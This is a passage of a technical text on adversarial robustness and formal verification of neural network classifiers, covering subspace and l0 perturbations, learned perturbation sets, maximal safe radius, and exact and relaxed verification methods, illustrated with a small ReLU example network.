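If P_S w = 0, no change in S affects the margin and r_S is infinite. With several classes, r_S is the smallest value the formula gives across all rival classes. For each rival, g is the difference between the two logits and w is the difference between their weight vectors.

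In the piece of the example network that contains a, w = (2, 0) and g = 1. In the piece that contains b, w = (1, 1) and g = 0.2.

| Allowed changes | P_S w at a | r_S at a | P_S w at b | r_S at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.141 |
| along (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.707 | (1, 1) | 0.141 |
| along (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.707 | (0, 0) | unlimited |
| along the x1 axis | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
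| along the x2 axis | (0, 0) | unlimited | (0, 1) | 0.2 |

The formula extends the current linear piece indefinitely, but all ten values are also correct for the actual network. For instance, the boundary point along the diagonal from a is (0.5, −0.5), which is still on the edge of the same piece. The path along the x2 axis leaves the piece, but f only rises there.

At other inputs the formula can be wrong. At (2, 0) it gives a radius of 2.12 along (1, 1), but f never falls below 2 on that line, so the true radius is infinite. Underestimating the radius is harmless, and for inputs in class A the formula can't overestimate it, because f is the largest of its four linear expressions and so never drops below the one that applies at the input. For class B the formula can overestimate the radius. At (−1, 0) the gradient is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, although the boundary point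 (0, 1) is only 1.41 away.

A subspace guarantee does not cover changes that have a component outside S. At a, for example, x2 can take any value without changing the class, but a change of −0.5 in x1 is enough to reach class B.

### Random subspaces

If S contains w, the restriction has no effect, and r_S = r. Fawzi and colleagues studied a random S, spanned by m independent, uniformly random directions. The formula gives r/r_S = ‖P_S w‖₂/‖w‖₂. For a random S, this ratio behaves like the length of the first m coordinates of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so the first m squares add up to m/d on average, and r_S is roughly √(d/m) times r.

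Their theorem makes this exact for affine classifiers, whose logits are linear functions plus constants. With K classes and any p > 0, the following holds with a probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)p:

√ζ₁·√(d/m)·r ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂·√(d/m)·r,

where

1/ζ₁ = 1 + 2√(ln(1/p)/m) + 2·ln(1/p)/m,

1/ζ₂ = the larger of p^(2/m)/e and 1 − √(2(1 − p^(2/m))).

The constants do not depend on d. Fawzi and colleagues plot them for p = 0.05, where both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. But for ten classes, p = 0.05 makes the guaranteed probability negative, so the result guarantees nothing. With p = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 97.8%, and at m = 250 r_S lies between 0.85 and 1.22 times √(d/m)·r. The bounds are much looser at m = 1, where even p = 0.05 gives factors of about 0.31 and 33. Some of this looseness is unavoidable because a single random direction can be almost perpendicular to w.

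At m = 1, the theorem describes noise in one random direction, which typically has to be about √d times longer than the worst-case change to alter the classification. For MNIST this factor is 28, which is consistent with the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, where random noise was harmless. The factor falls quickly as m grows. If an attacker can use a random 1% of the dimensions, it is 10, and a change ten times larger than an invisible one may still be invisible.

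For nonlinear classifiers, the result also depends on how strongly the boundary bends. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, and then do the same for the other side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere along the boundary. It is 0 for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The theorem requires

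κ·r ≤ 0.2·m/(ζ₂·d),

and under this condition the two bounds hold with additional factors of 0.875 on the left and 1.45 on the right. With two classes the probability is at least 1 − 4p. With K classes it is at least 1 − 4(K + 2)p, and the condition applies only to rivals whose boundary with the predicted class is close enough to matter.

This is a strong condition when m is small. For MNIST and m = 1, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 3,920·ζ₂ times the distance from x to the boundary. For m = 49, the factor is 80·ζ₂.

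The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but the boundary of a ReLU network has corners. In the example network, no ball inside class B can touch the boundary at the corner (0.5, 0.5), so κ is infinite there. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to ReLU networks such as VGG-F and VGG-19, two of the image classifiers in the experiments. The experiments on these networks test whether the scaling also holds where the proof does not apply.

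Fawzi and colleagues measured r_S and r on 1,000 random samples per network, with a new random subspace for each sample, and divided r_S/r by √(d/m). A result of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
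| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is very good. The lengths come from an attack that repeatedly linearises the network, so shorter changes may exist, but such errors would spoil the ratio only if they affected r and r_S very differently. Plots of two-dimensional slices also show boundaries that are nearly flat except where the boundaries with two different rival classes meet. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that such slices do not determine κ.

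They also tried a nonrandom subspace, spanned by shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made the network classify an image as "Pineapple". One example proves little about structured subspaces in general, and the theorem does not cover a subspace an attacker chooses.

### Changing a few coordinates

In a coordinate subspace S, the coordinates in a set T can vary and the others are zero. The projection P_S w keeps the entries of w in T and replaces the rest with zeros. The l0 ball of radius t around x is the union of all the coordinate subspaces with t free coordinates, shifted to x. Label robustness on the ball is therefore equivalent to label robustness on every one of these shifted subspaces. Their number grows quickly with t. For an MNIST image, there are 784 for t = 1, about 307,000 for t = 2 and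 about 80 million for t = 3.

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, compute upper and lower bounds on the l0 radius. They restrict inputs to values from 0 to 1, which keeps the freed coordinates from growing without limit. For each set T, they define the subspace sensitivity as the largest drop in the predicted class's softmax value that is possible when only the coordinates in T change:

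sensitivity of T at x = p_k(x) − inf p_k(x′), with k = N(x),

where the infimum covers all x′ that agree with x outside T.

The method starts at t = 1 and works upwards. It evaluates the network on a grid of values for every choice of t coordinates and finds the input with the largest drop. If that input keeps its label, t becomes the new lower bound. Otherwise, the search stops with a safe radius of t − 1. For the upper bound, the method applies the most damaging changes one at a time until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

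On a small network for MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the average estimate over 5,300 images was 1.97 pixels after t = 1 and 2.1 at the end. A single image took less than 0.1 seconds at t = 1. For one difficult image, the upper bound started at 27 pixels, and the uncertainty shrank from 26 pixels to 1 when t rose from 1 to 2. The method scales to large networks if it is stopped at t = 1. On one ImageNet photograph, the bounds for AlexNet met at 2 pixels, while the estimate for VGG-16 was 15.

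The upper bounds are reliable, since each comes with a misclassified input. The lower bounds are weaker than Ruan and colleagues claim. Their proof assumes that if any change of t pixels alters the label, the change that most reduces the original label's softmax value does so too. This is true for two classes but not for three. Suppose the softmax values at x are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A change to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 keeps the label with a drop of 0.20, while a change to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 alters it with a drop of only 0.15. The method would check only the first change and report the image as safe.

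The grid leaves a further gap. Its step on MNIST was 0.25, and only a Lipschitz constant, which the label check does not use, bounds the error between grid points. In the example network at b, with x2 fixed and x1 free between 0 and 1, the only input in class B is x1 = 0, and a grid at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 misses it. Ruan and colleagues also state that computing the l0 radius is NP-hard, but they only count the evaluations in their own grid search, which does not rule out a faster method.

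### Fixing some features

Research on explanations uses coordinate subspaces in the opposite direction, by asking which features have to stay fixed for the label to be safe. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define a distance-restricted abductive explanation as a minimal set E of features such that the label is constant on

U(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in E, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ}.

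"Minimal" means that removing any feature from E breaks the property. The counterpart is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features such that changing only those features, within distance δ, can change the label. Without a limit on distance, the smallest contrastive explanation has as many features as the smallest l0 change that alters the label.

At b, with l∞ balls, the explanation depends on the radius:

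- δ = 0.05: no change alters the label, so the explanation is empty.
- δ = 0.15: changing either input alone leaves g at 0.05 or more, but changing both can lower it to −0.1. Fixing x1 is enough, and so is fixing x2, so there are two explanations.
- δ = 0.25: either input alone can lower g to −0.05, so both have to stay fixed.

De Palma and colleagues compute such sets with a verifier. Their algorithm starts with no free features and tries to free more, one at a time or in groups. If the verifier proves the label is still constant, the features stay free. If it finds a counterexample for a single feature, that feature belongs to the explanation. The verifier can also time out. In that case, earlier methods added the feature to the explanation and kept it fixed. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as unknown and let it vary in later queries. By monotonicity, the larger set of free features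 makes a counterexample more likely, so the search can show which other features are decisive.

The experiment used MNIST images and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, with an l∞ radius of 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The older definition gave explanations of 452 pixels on average, took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples. The new definition took about 74 minutes and gave 457 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were unknown. The other 327 pixels are verified to leave the label unchanged when they all change together, each by up to 0.25. This guarantee holds only if every pixel in the explanation keeps its exact value, and changing the unknown pixels may be harmless. The averages come from only three images.

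### Transformations with a parameter range

Some changes are easier to describe by how they arise than by their size. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, describe a perturbation by a function T(x, θ), with the letters changed here, and a range I for the parameters θ. The perturbation set is

U(x) = {T(x, θ) : θ is in I}.

A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel. A translation shifts the image by i rows and j columns and fills the gap with zeros. Both then clip pixel values to [0, 1]. An l∞ ball also fits this form, with a separate parameter for each pixel. The perturbation set need not contain the original image x. For example, a set of shifts by 1 to 3 rows excludes it.

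Before the cut-off, brightness changes form a one-dimensional subspace along (1, 1, …, 1), so the projection formula applies. Dividing the l2 length by √d gives the brightness level. For a linear margin g, the label first changes at level |g| divided by the absolute value of the sum of the weights. In the example network, this level is 1/2 = 0.5 at a and 0.2/2 = 0.1 at b. A brightness change of level c lies inside the l∞ ball of radius |c|, so any guarantee for that ball covers it.

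A small norm ball around an image does not generally contain the image's translations and rotations. Shifting a white line one pixel wide on a black background by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, the full range, so an l∞ guarantee of radius 0.1 does not cover the shift. For rotations, the perturbation set also depends on the rule that computes new pixel values from old ones, because rotated pixels do not land exactly on the grid. A specification such as "all rotations within 5 degrees", the example in the ISO/IEC standard, is incomplete without that rule.

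If we treat the two inputs of the example network as a point in the plane and rotate it around the origin, the perturbation set is an arc. The label at a stays the same for every rotation of less than 90 degrees in either direction, even though an 80-degree rotation moves the point by about 1.29, more than twice the distance from a to the boundary. At b, an anticlockwise rotation of 12.4 degrees is enough to reach class B.

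A guarantee for each transformation separately does not extend to their combinations. Rotating a by 60 degrees keeps its label, and so does changing its brightness by −0.3. Applying the rotation and then the brightness change gives (0.2, 0.57), where f = 0.77 and the class is B.

### Admissible inputs

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the perturbation set from the failure condition. In their definition, an input x′ shows a failure at x if it meets three constraints:

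- admissibility: x′ belongs to a set X̃ of allowed inputs;
- distance: a measure μ(x, x′) satisfies a condition with parameter α, usually μ(x, x′) ≤ α;
- target behaviour: the network's behaviour at x′ differs from that at x in a specified way, with parameter β.

In the notation above, U(x) contains the inputs that satisfy the admissibility and distance constraints, and the network is robust at x if none of them satisfies the target constraint. In the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, X̃ contains the images with pixel values from 0 to 1, μ is the l2 distance, and the target behaviour is a particular wrong label. One can exclude unrealistic inputs by shrinking X̃ or replacing μ with a measure of similarity in meaning.

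Izza and Marques-Silva add a predicate to the ball in the same way, but note that tools based on automated reasoning usually assume unconstrained inputs. For example, if the rest of the system ensures that x1 is never below 0.6, adding this limit as a predicate makes label robustness hold at a for every δ, because the network predicts A wherever x1 > 0.5. The guarantee does not apply if a fault then produces x1 = 0.45. A limit on pixel values is safe, since an image file cannot contain other values, but a predicate for "realistic photograph" is less safe because nobody has an exact definition of one.

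### Sets learned from data

Wong and Kolter replace the missing definition with examples. They start from pairs of an input x and a changed version x̃, such as the same scene under different lighting, and train a generator G(z, x) that takes a vector z and returns a changed version of x. The learned set is

U(x) = {G(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ δ}.

The radius δ now applies to z rather than to pixels. The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that learns to encode each change as a short vector and reconstruct the changed input from it. Wong and Kolter prove that training this model well enough gives what they call the necessary subset property, which means that for each pair, U(x) contains an input close to x̃. The error goes to zero in the theoretical limit, though they note that such models may not be able to reach that limit.

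The average error on held-out images was 0.005 for twelve kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10, such as blur and fog, and 0.006 for lighting changes. If 0.005 is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.07 per pixel value, which is not negligible. Label robustness on U(x) does not cover x̃ if x̃ is close to U(x) but outside it. If every real change lies within a distance e of U(x), a proof has to cover U(x) and a ball of radius e around each of its points. This larger set contains the real changes, so the guarantee extends to them by monotonicity.

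Wong and Kolter attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers within the learned set of corruptions. They chose radii of 3.9 and 10.2 because half of the encoded corruptions lie within the first and three quarters within the second. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier still classified correctly.

| Training | No change | Attack, δ = 3.9 | Attack, δ = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
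| Ordinary | 95.2 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On corrupted images | 90.6 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Against l2 attacks | 90.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Against l∞ attacks | 89.7 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Against attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training against l2 or l∞ attacks helped considerably, although neither kind of ball was designed to contain fog or blur. The models in the last two rows have an advantage because they were trained on the same learned set used in the test. These numbers come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Even a proof for δ = 10.2 would not cover the quarter of encoded corruptions beyond that radius, or any kind of change that the training pairs do not represent.

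### Word substitutions

Text has no small changes in the sense of an lp ball, because a word is either the same or different. A common approach gives each word a list of permitted substitutes and defines U(x) as the set of all sentences formed by choosing the original word or one of its substitutes at each position. Wong and Kolter include word substitutions among the perturbation sets with an exact mathematical definition. The l0 measure still makes sense for text, as the number of words that differ.

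Such a set is finite, so one could in principle check every sentence in it, but with five options at each of 20 positions it contains about 95 trillion sentences. Testing one substitution at a time can miss combinations that change the label. For example, suppose that at b, x1 can be 0.2 or 0.05 and x2 can be 1 or 0.85. Neither substitution alone changes the label, but both together give g = −0.1 and class B.

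A network for text first converts each word into a vector, so a verifier can enclose the vectors of all permitted words at each position in a box. Robustness on the boxes implies robustness on the sentences, but the boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, and a failure at one of these is a false alarm. Even a complete proof covers only the permitted substitutions, not a different word order, an added word or a spelling mistake. If a permitted word changes the meaning of the sentence and therefore its correct label, the proof requires the network to give the new sentence the wrong label.

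## The maximal admissible radius and how it is computed

Local robustness definitions take a radius δ as given. One can instead fix the property and look for the largest δ at which it holds. For label robustness at x, this is the maximal admissible radius,

r*(x) = sup {δ ≥ 0 : N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ}.

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, calls r*(x) the maximum safe radius. Papers on attacks often speak of the minimal adversarial distortion, the distance from x to the nearest input with another label:

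d(x) = inf {‖x′ − x‖ : N(x′) ≠ N(x)}.

The two definitions agree. If δ < d(x), every differently labelled input is further than δ from x, so δ is safe, and therefore r*(x) ≥ d(x). If δ > d(x), some differently labelled input lies within δ of x, so δ is unsafe, and therefore r*(x) ≤ d(x). If all inputs have the same label, both values are infinite.

The proof does not settle whether the radius δ = d(x) is safe, and it can be either safe or unsafe. At a = (1, 0), every radius below 0.5 is safe, so r*(a) = 0.5. But the closed ball of radius 0.5 contains (0.5, 0), where g = 0 and the class is B, so the supremum is not attained. At the origin, which belongs to class B, r* is also 0.5 in the l∞ norm, but the radius 0.5 is safe because f never exceeds 1 in the ball. The two points differ because ties go to class B. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the radius as the largest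 safe δ, which does not exist at a.

This is a technicality for the lp norms, but it matters when distances are discrete. Under l0, if at least two pixels must change to alter the label, then r* = 2, although only one pixel can safely change.

The label jumps at the decision boundary, but r* changes gradually. Let x and y have the same label. Any input z with a different label from x also has a different label from y, and ‖z − y‖ ≤ ‖z − x‖ + ‖x − y‖. Taking the infimum over all such z gives r*(y) ≤ r*(x) + ‖x − y‖. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives

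|r*(x) − r*(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖,

so r* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 within a decision region. The inequality also holds across the boundary. If x and y have different labels, neither radius can exceed the distance between them.

If R is a certified radius at x, any input at distance s < R from x therefore has a radius of at least R − s. Since r*(a) = 0.5, the input (0.8, 0), which is 0.2 from a, has a radius of at least 0.3. Its radius is exactly 0.3.

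### The radius for output changes

For output robustness, the radius depends on how fast the output can move away from f(x). The local modulus of continuity at x records the largest output change within each radius r:

ω_x(r) = sup {|f(x′) − f(x)| : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}.

For a network with several logits, ω_x(r) is the largest change in any of them. It starts at 0 and never decreases, since a larger ball contains the smaller one. The maximal radius for a tolerance ε is

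r*_ε(x) = sup {r ≥ 0 : ω_x(r) ≤ ε}.

In the l∞ norm, ω_a(r) = 2r at a, so a tolerance of ε = 0.4 gives a radius of 0.2. The supremum is attained because f is continuous and a change of exactly ε is within tolerance.

The radius is a generalised inverse of ω_x rather than an ordinary one, because the equation ω_x(r) = ε may have many solutions or none. At (−1, 0), for example, f is 0 throughout the l∞ ball of radius 0.5, and ω_x(r) = max(0, 2r − 1). For ε = 0, every r up to 0.5 solves the equation, and the supremum is 0.5. If f has jumps, ω_x can skip the value ε, and the supremum is then the r at which ω_x jumps past ε.

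Continuity at x means r*_ε(x) is positive for every ε > 0. Lipschitz robustness with parameters (δ, L) means ω_x(r) ≤ L·r for every r up to δ.

The table compares three radii in the l∞ norm, assuming that each predicted class is correct. The last column uses strong classification robustness, which requires the true class's softmax value to stay at or above 0.52.

| Input | Class | Label radius | Output radius, ε = 0.4 | Strong classification radius, η = 0.52 |
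|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| b = (0.2, 1) | A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| (−1, 0) | B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.96 |

Inputs a and b have the same output radius, although b is five times closer to the decision boundary, because the output radius depends only on how steep f is around the input. Output radii therefore cannot be used to identify which predictions would change under a small perturbation of the input.

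### Radii for other perturbation sets

For perturbation sets other than balls, a radius makes sense only if the sets are nested, meaning that U_r(x) is contained in U_s(x) whenever r ≤ s. Then if s is safe, every smaller r is safe too, so the safe values form an interval that starts at 0, and r* is its upper end.

If the sets U_r(b) are not nested, the safe values of r can have gaps. Suppose a faulty sensor lowers the second coordinate of b by exactly r, so that U_r(b) contains only the point (0.2, 1 − r). The class is A for r < 0.2, B from 0.2 to 1.8, and A again beyond 1.8, where the point has passed through the wedge. A binary search between 0 and 4 would first test r = 2, find the label unchanged, and discard everything below 2. It would then report a radius of about 4, although an error of 0.2 already changes the label.

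Letting U_r(x) contain the effects of every error up to r fixes this and gives a radius of 0.2. The same fix applies to rotations by exactly r degrees or blurring with a filter of exactly r pixels. Scaling a fixed set S of changes, with U_r(x) = {x + r·v : v is in S}, gives a nested family if S contains the line segment from 0 to each of its points. Every convex set that contains 0 has this property, but a ring around 0 does not.

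### The closed form for linear classifiers

If the margin is linear, r* has a formula. Let g(x + v) = g(x) + ⟨w, v⟩ with g(x) > 0. By the definition of the dual norm, the lowest margin in the lp ball of radius δ is

g(x) − δ·‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

It reaches zero at δ = g(x)/‖w‖_q. The same argument with signs reversed applies when g(x) is negative, so

r*(x) = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

For the l2 norm, this is the subspace formula with the whole space as the subspace.

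At b, g = 0.2 and w = (1, 1), so the radius is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 in l2, 0.2/2 = 0.1 in l∞ and 0.2/1 = 0.2 in l1. At a, every dual norm of w = (2, 0) is 2, so the radius is 0.5 in all three norms. Like the subspace radii, these values are exact for the full network.

### Binary search with a complete verifier

Most networks have too many linear pieces for a single formula. A verifier answers the simpler question of whether one given δ is safe. It is sound if it never declares an unsafe ball safe, and complete if it always reaches the correct verdict, given enough time. As Katz and colleagues observed, binary search turns such a tool into a method for finding r* to any desired precision:

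1. Start with a safe radius, such as 0, and an unsafe one, such as the distance to any differently labelled input.
2. Ask the verifier about the midpoint.
3. If the verifier proves the ball safe, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound. If it returns a counterexample, the distance to that counterexample becomes the new upper bound.
4. Repeat until the gap is small enough.

At b, the point (−0.1, 0.6) belongs to class B and gives an initial upper bound of 0.4 on r* in l∞. If each counterexample lies at the edge of its ball, the search finds that the radii 0.2 and 0.1 are unsafe, then that 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875 are safe. After these five queries, r* is between 0.0875 and 0.1. After nine queries, the gap between the bounds is below 0.001.

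Each query can require a lot of computation. A verifier can fix every ReLU as active or inactive and solve one linear problem for each combination, up to 2ⁿ problems for n neurons. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, postpones these splits and uses bounds on each neuron's argument to avoid many of them. A neuron whose argument keeps the same sign throughout the ball is stable and needs no split, but fewer neurons are stable in larger balls. At b with δ = 0.2, the first argument lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and the second between −1.2 and −0.4, so both neurons are stable and one linear problem is enough.

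If the verifier runs out of time, whether the midpoint is safe remains unknown. The search can continue with smaller radii to raise the lower bound, but the gap between the bounds may not close.

### Direct minimisation

An alternative is to minimise the distance itself, with the network's equations as constraints. For an input in class A of the example network, and the l∞ norm, the problem is

minimise s, subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ s for every i, and f(x′) ≤ 1.

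The ReLUs are the only non-linear part. If the argument t of a neuron is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable z that can only be 0 or 1 describes its output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ t − l·(1 − z).

With z = 1, the constraints force y = t, so the neuron is active. With z = 0, they force y = 0 and t ≤ 0, so it is inactive. The result is a mixed-integer linear program that standard solvers can handle. The l1 norm also gives a linear objective, while l2 requires a quadratic one. With several classes, the solver minimises over all rival classes.

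The values l and u must be valid wherever the minimum could lie. An attack supplies a suitable search region, because the nearest adversarial input is no further away than the one the attack found. At b, the upper bound is 0.4, and throughout that region the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The problem then reduces to finding the nearest point with x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which is (0.1, 0.9) at s = 0.1.

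While it runs, the solver records the distance to the closest counterexample found so far and a lower bound on the distance to any counterexample. If it stops early, r* still lies between these two values.

Solvers accept ≤ but not <, so for an input in class B the constraint becomes f(x′) ≥ 1, which includes ties that still belong to class B. The computed radius is correct if class A begins immediately beyond the tie. If the margin reaches zero without changing sign, the computed radius is too small, but the robustness guarantee still holds within it.

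A third exact method searches the linear pieces in order of their distance from x. In each piece, it finds the nearest point on the decision boundary by solving a convex problem, which is linear for l1 and l∞. It stops when the next piece is no closer to x than the nearest boundary point found so far.

From (−1, 0), the search starts in the left quarter of the plane, where f is 0 and there is no boundary. The upper and lower quarters are each 0.5 away in l∞, and their nearest boundary points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both at distance 1. The right quarter is also at distance 1, so it cannot contain a closer boundary point, and r* = 1. The search works well if r* is small and the ball crosses few pieces, but in the worst case it has to visit exponentially many.

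### Lower bounds from relaxations

Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing the set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no output of another class, the ball is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce that output. The largest δ at which such a proof succeeds is a certified radius, and it never exceeds r*.

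The simplest version propagates intervals. In the l∞ ball of radius δ around a, both neurons have arguments between 1 − 2δ and 1 + 2δ. For δ up to 0.5, their sum is at least 2 − 4δ, so g ≥ 1 − 4δ and every δ below 0.25 is safe. The true radius is twice that. Interval propagation underestimates it because it bounds each neuron separately, but the two can't reach their minimums at the same time, since the first needs a low x2 and the second a high x2.

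Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on the inputs. At a, it adds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to get 2·x1, whose minimum is 2 − 2δ, and recovers the full radius of 0.5. For a neuron that can be active or inactive, Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the standard relaxation, which encloses its output between two straight lines:

α·t ≤ y ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

When the radius δ of the ball around (−1, 0) exceeds 0.5, both neurons need this relaxation. Each argument lies between l = −1 − 2δ and u = −1 + 2δ. Adding the two upper lines gives f ≤ 1.5·(2δ − 1), which is at most 1 for δ up to 0.83, so the certified radius is 0.83. Interval bounds give f ≤ 2·(2δ − 1) and a certified radius of 0.75. Both are below the true radius of 1.

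Splitting into cases by whether the first neuron is active closes the gap. When δ = 1, x1 ≤ 0 and x2 lies between −1 and 1. If the first neuron is inactive, f equals the second neuron's output, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is active, x2 ≥ −x1 ≥ 0, so the second is inactive and f = x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This single split proves that the whole ball is in class B. Many current complete verifiers are based on branch and bound, which repeats this process, relaxing first and splitting only where the relaxation is inconclusive.

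A certified lower bound on the maximal radius requires a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs within that radius. SobolBox instead samples the network to search for extreme outputs, and it reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds rule out a violation. This search can miss outputs, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verdict as unsound. A radius obtained this way may be a good estimate, but it is not certified.

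### Upper bounds from attacks

If the network gives an input x′ a different label from x, then r*(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖. This bound can be checked by running the network once on x′, however the attack found it. Searching along the line from x to x′ often finds a closer input with a different label, which lowers the bound. For example, the origin is at l∞ distance 1 from b, but on the line from b to the origin the label already changes at distance 0.167.

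A gradient attack at b decreases both coordinates equally and reaches the boundary at exactly 0.1. The same attack fails at (−1, 0) because the gradient there is zero and gives no direction, so a failed attack proves nothing about r*.

A certified radius and an adversarial example together give a bracket:

certified radius ≤ r*(x) ≤ distance to the adversarial example.

The table shows the brackets in l∞. The upper bounds come from line searches towards the origin for a and b, and towards b for (−1, 0).

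| Input | Lower bound, intervals | Lower bound, linear relaxation | r* | Upper bound, line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.09 |

Some methods compute both upper and lower bounds. Wu and Kwiatkowska's group treat the search as a game in which one player selects a feature of the image and the other changes pixels within it. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves at random, computes the upper bounds. A* search, using a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining distance, computes the lower bounds. Both searches run on a finite grid of inputs, and a Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change between grid points. Wu proves that the bounds converge to the optimum.

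An upper bound can also hold for a whole class of networks. The theorem of Daniely and Mehalel on random convolutional networks, from February 2026, is a bound of this kind, with r*(x) at most of order ‖x‖/√d in the l2 norm. Their proof sketch resembles the linear formula |g|/‖w‖. With high probability over the random weights, for constants A and C,

- the output at x has absolute value at most A;
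- the gradient at x has length at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within distance 2A/C of x.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2A/C changes the output by at least 4A/3, which is more than A, so the sign flips. For a linear function, A/C would be enough, and the factor of 2 allows for curvature. A longer argument replaces the continuous path with a single gradient step.

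The distance 2A/C stays bounded as the input grows. If most coordinates of x are bounded away from zero, ‖x‖ is of order √d, which gives the stated rate. The rate is essentially optimal, because even a random linear classifier usually requires a change of this order. The theorem also requires that the number of channels not grow too much from layer to layer. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU networks.

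### Why exact computation is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in their earlier Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the property consists of linear constraints on inputs and outputs. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The NP-complete ones are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

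The problem is to decide whether a violating input exists. The list of neurons active at such an input can serve as the proof, because fixing the list leaves a linear problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

A short construction shows why the question is hard even for label robustness in a single ball. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Give each of the n variables an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the literal "not xᵢ" have the value 1 − xᵢ. The margin g is the sum of two kinds of terms:

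- for each clause, max(0, 1 − the sum of its three literal values);
- for each variable, xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), which equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ.

No term of g is negative, so g = 0 only if every term is zero. The terms of the second kind are all zero only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the terms of the first kind are then all zero only if every clause is true. So g can reach 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. At the centre (0.5, …, 0.5), g = n/2 and the class is A. The l∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the centre is the whole input box, and it contains a class B input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast test for label robustness, even one that handles only networks with one hidden layer, would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

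In this construction, r* is 0.5 if the formula has a solution and larger otherwise, possibly only slightly. The argument therefore does not exclude a fast algorithm that approximates r*. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal l1 distortion of a ReLU network with n neurons within a factor of 0.99·ln n. For n = 10,000, this factor is about 9.

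Both results concern the worst case over all ReLU networks, including ones built to encode logical puzzles, so they do not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. They do imply that any fast method will very likely leave a large gap between its lower and upper bounds on some networks.

### Floating-point arithmetic

The proofs above use exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. At the input (2⁻²⁵, 1), the exact value of g is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, so the class is A. A computer using 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum 1 + 2⁻²⁵ to 1, obtains g = 0 and assigns class B. The implemented network therefore has a slightly different boundary from the exact one.

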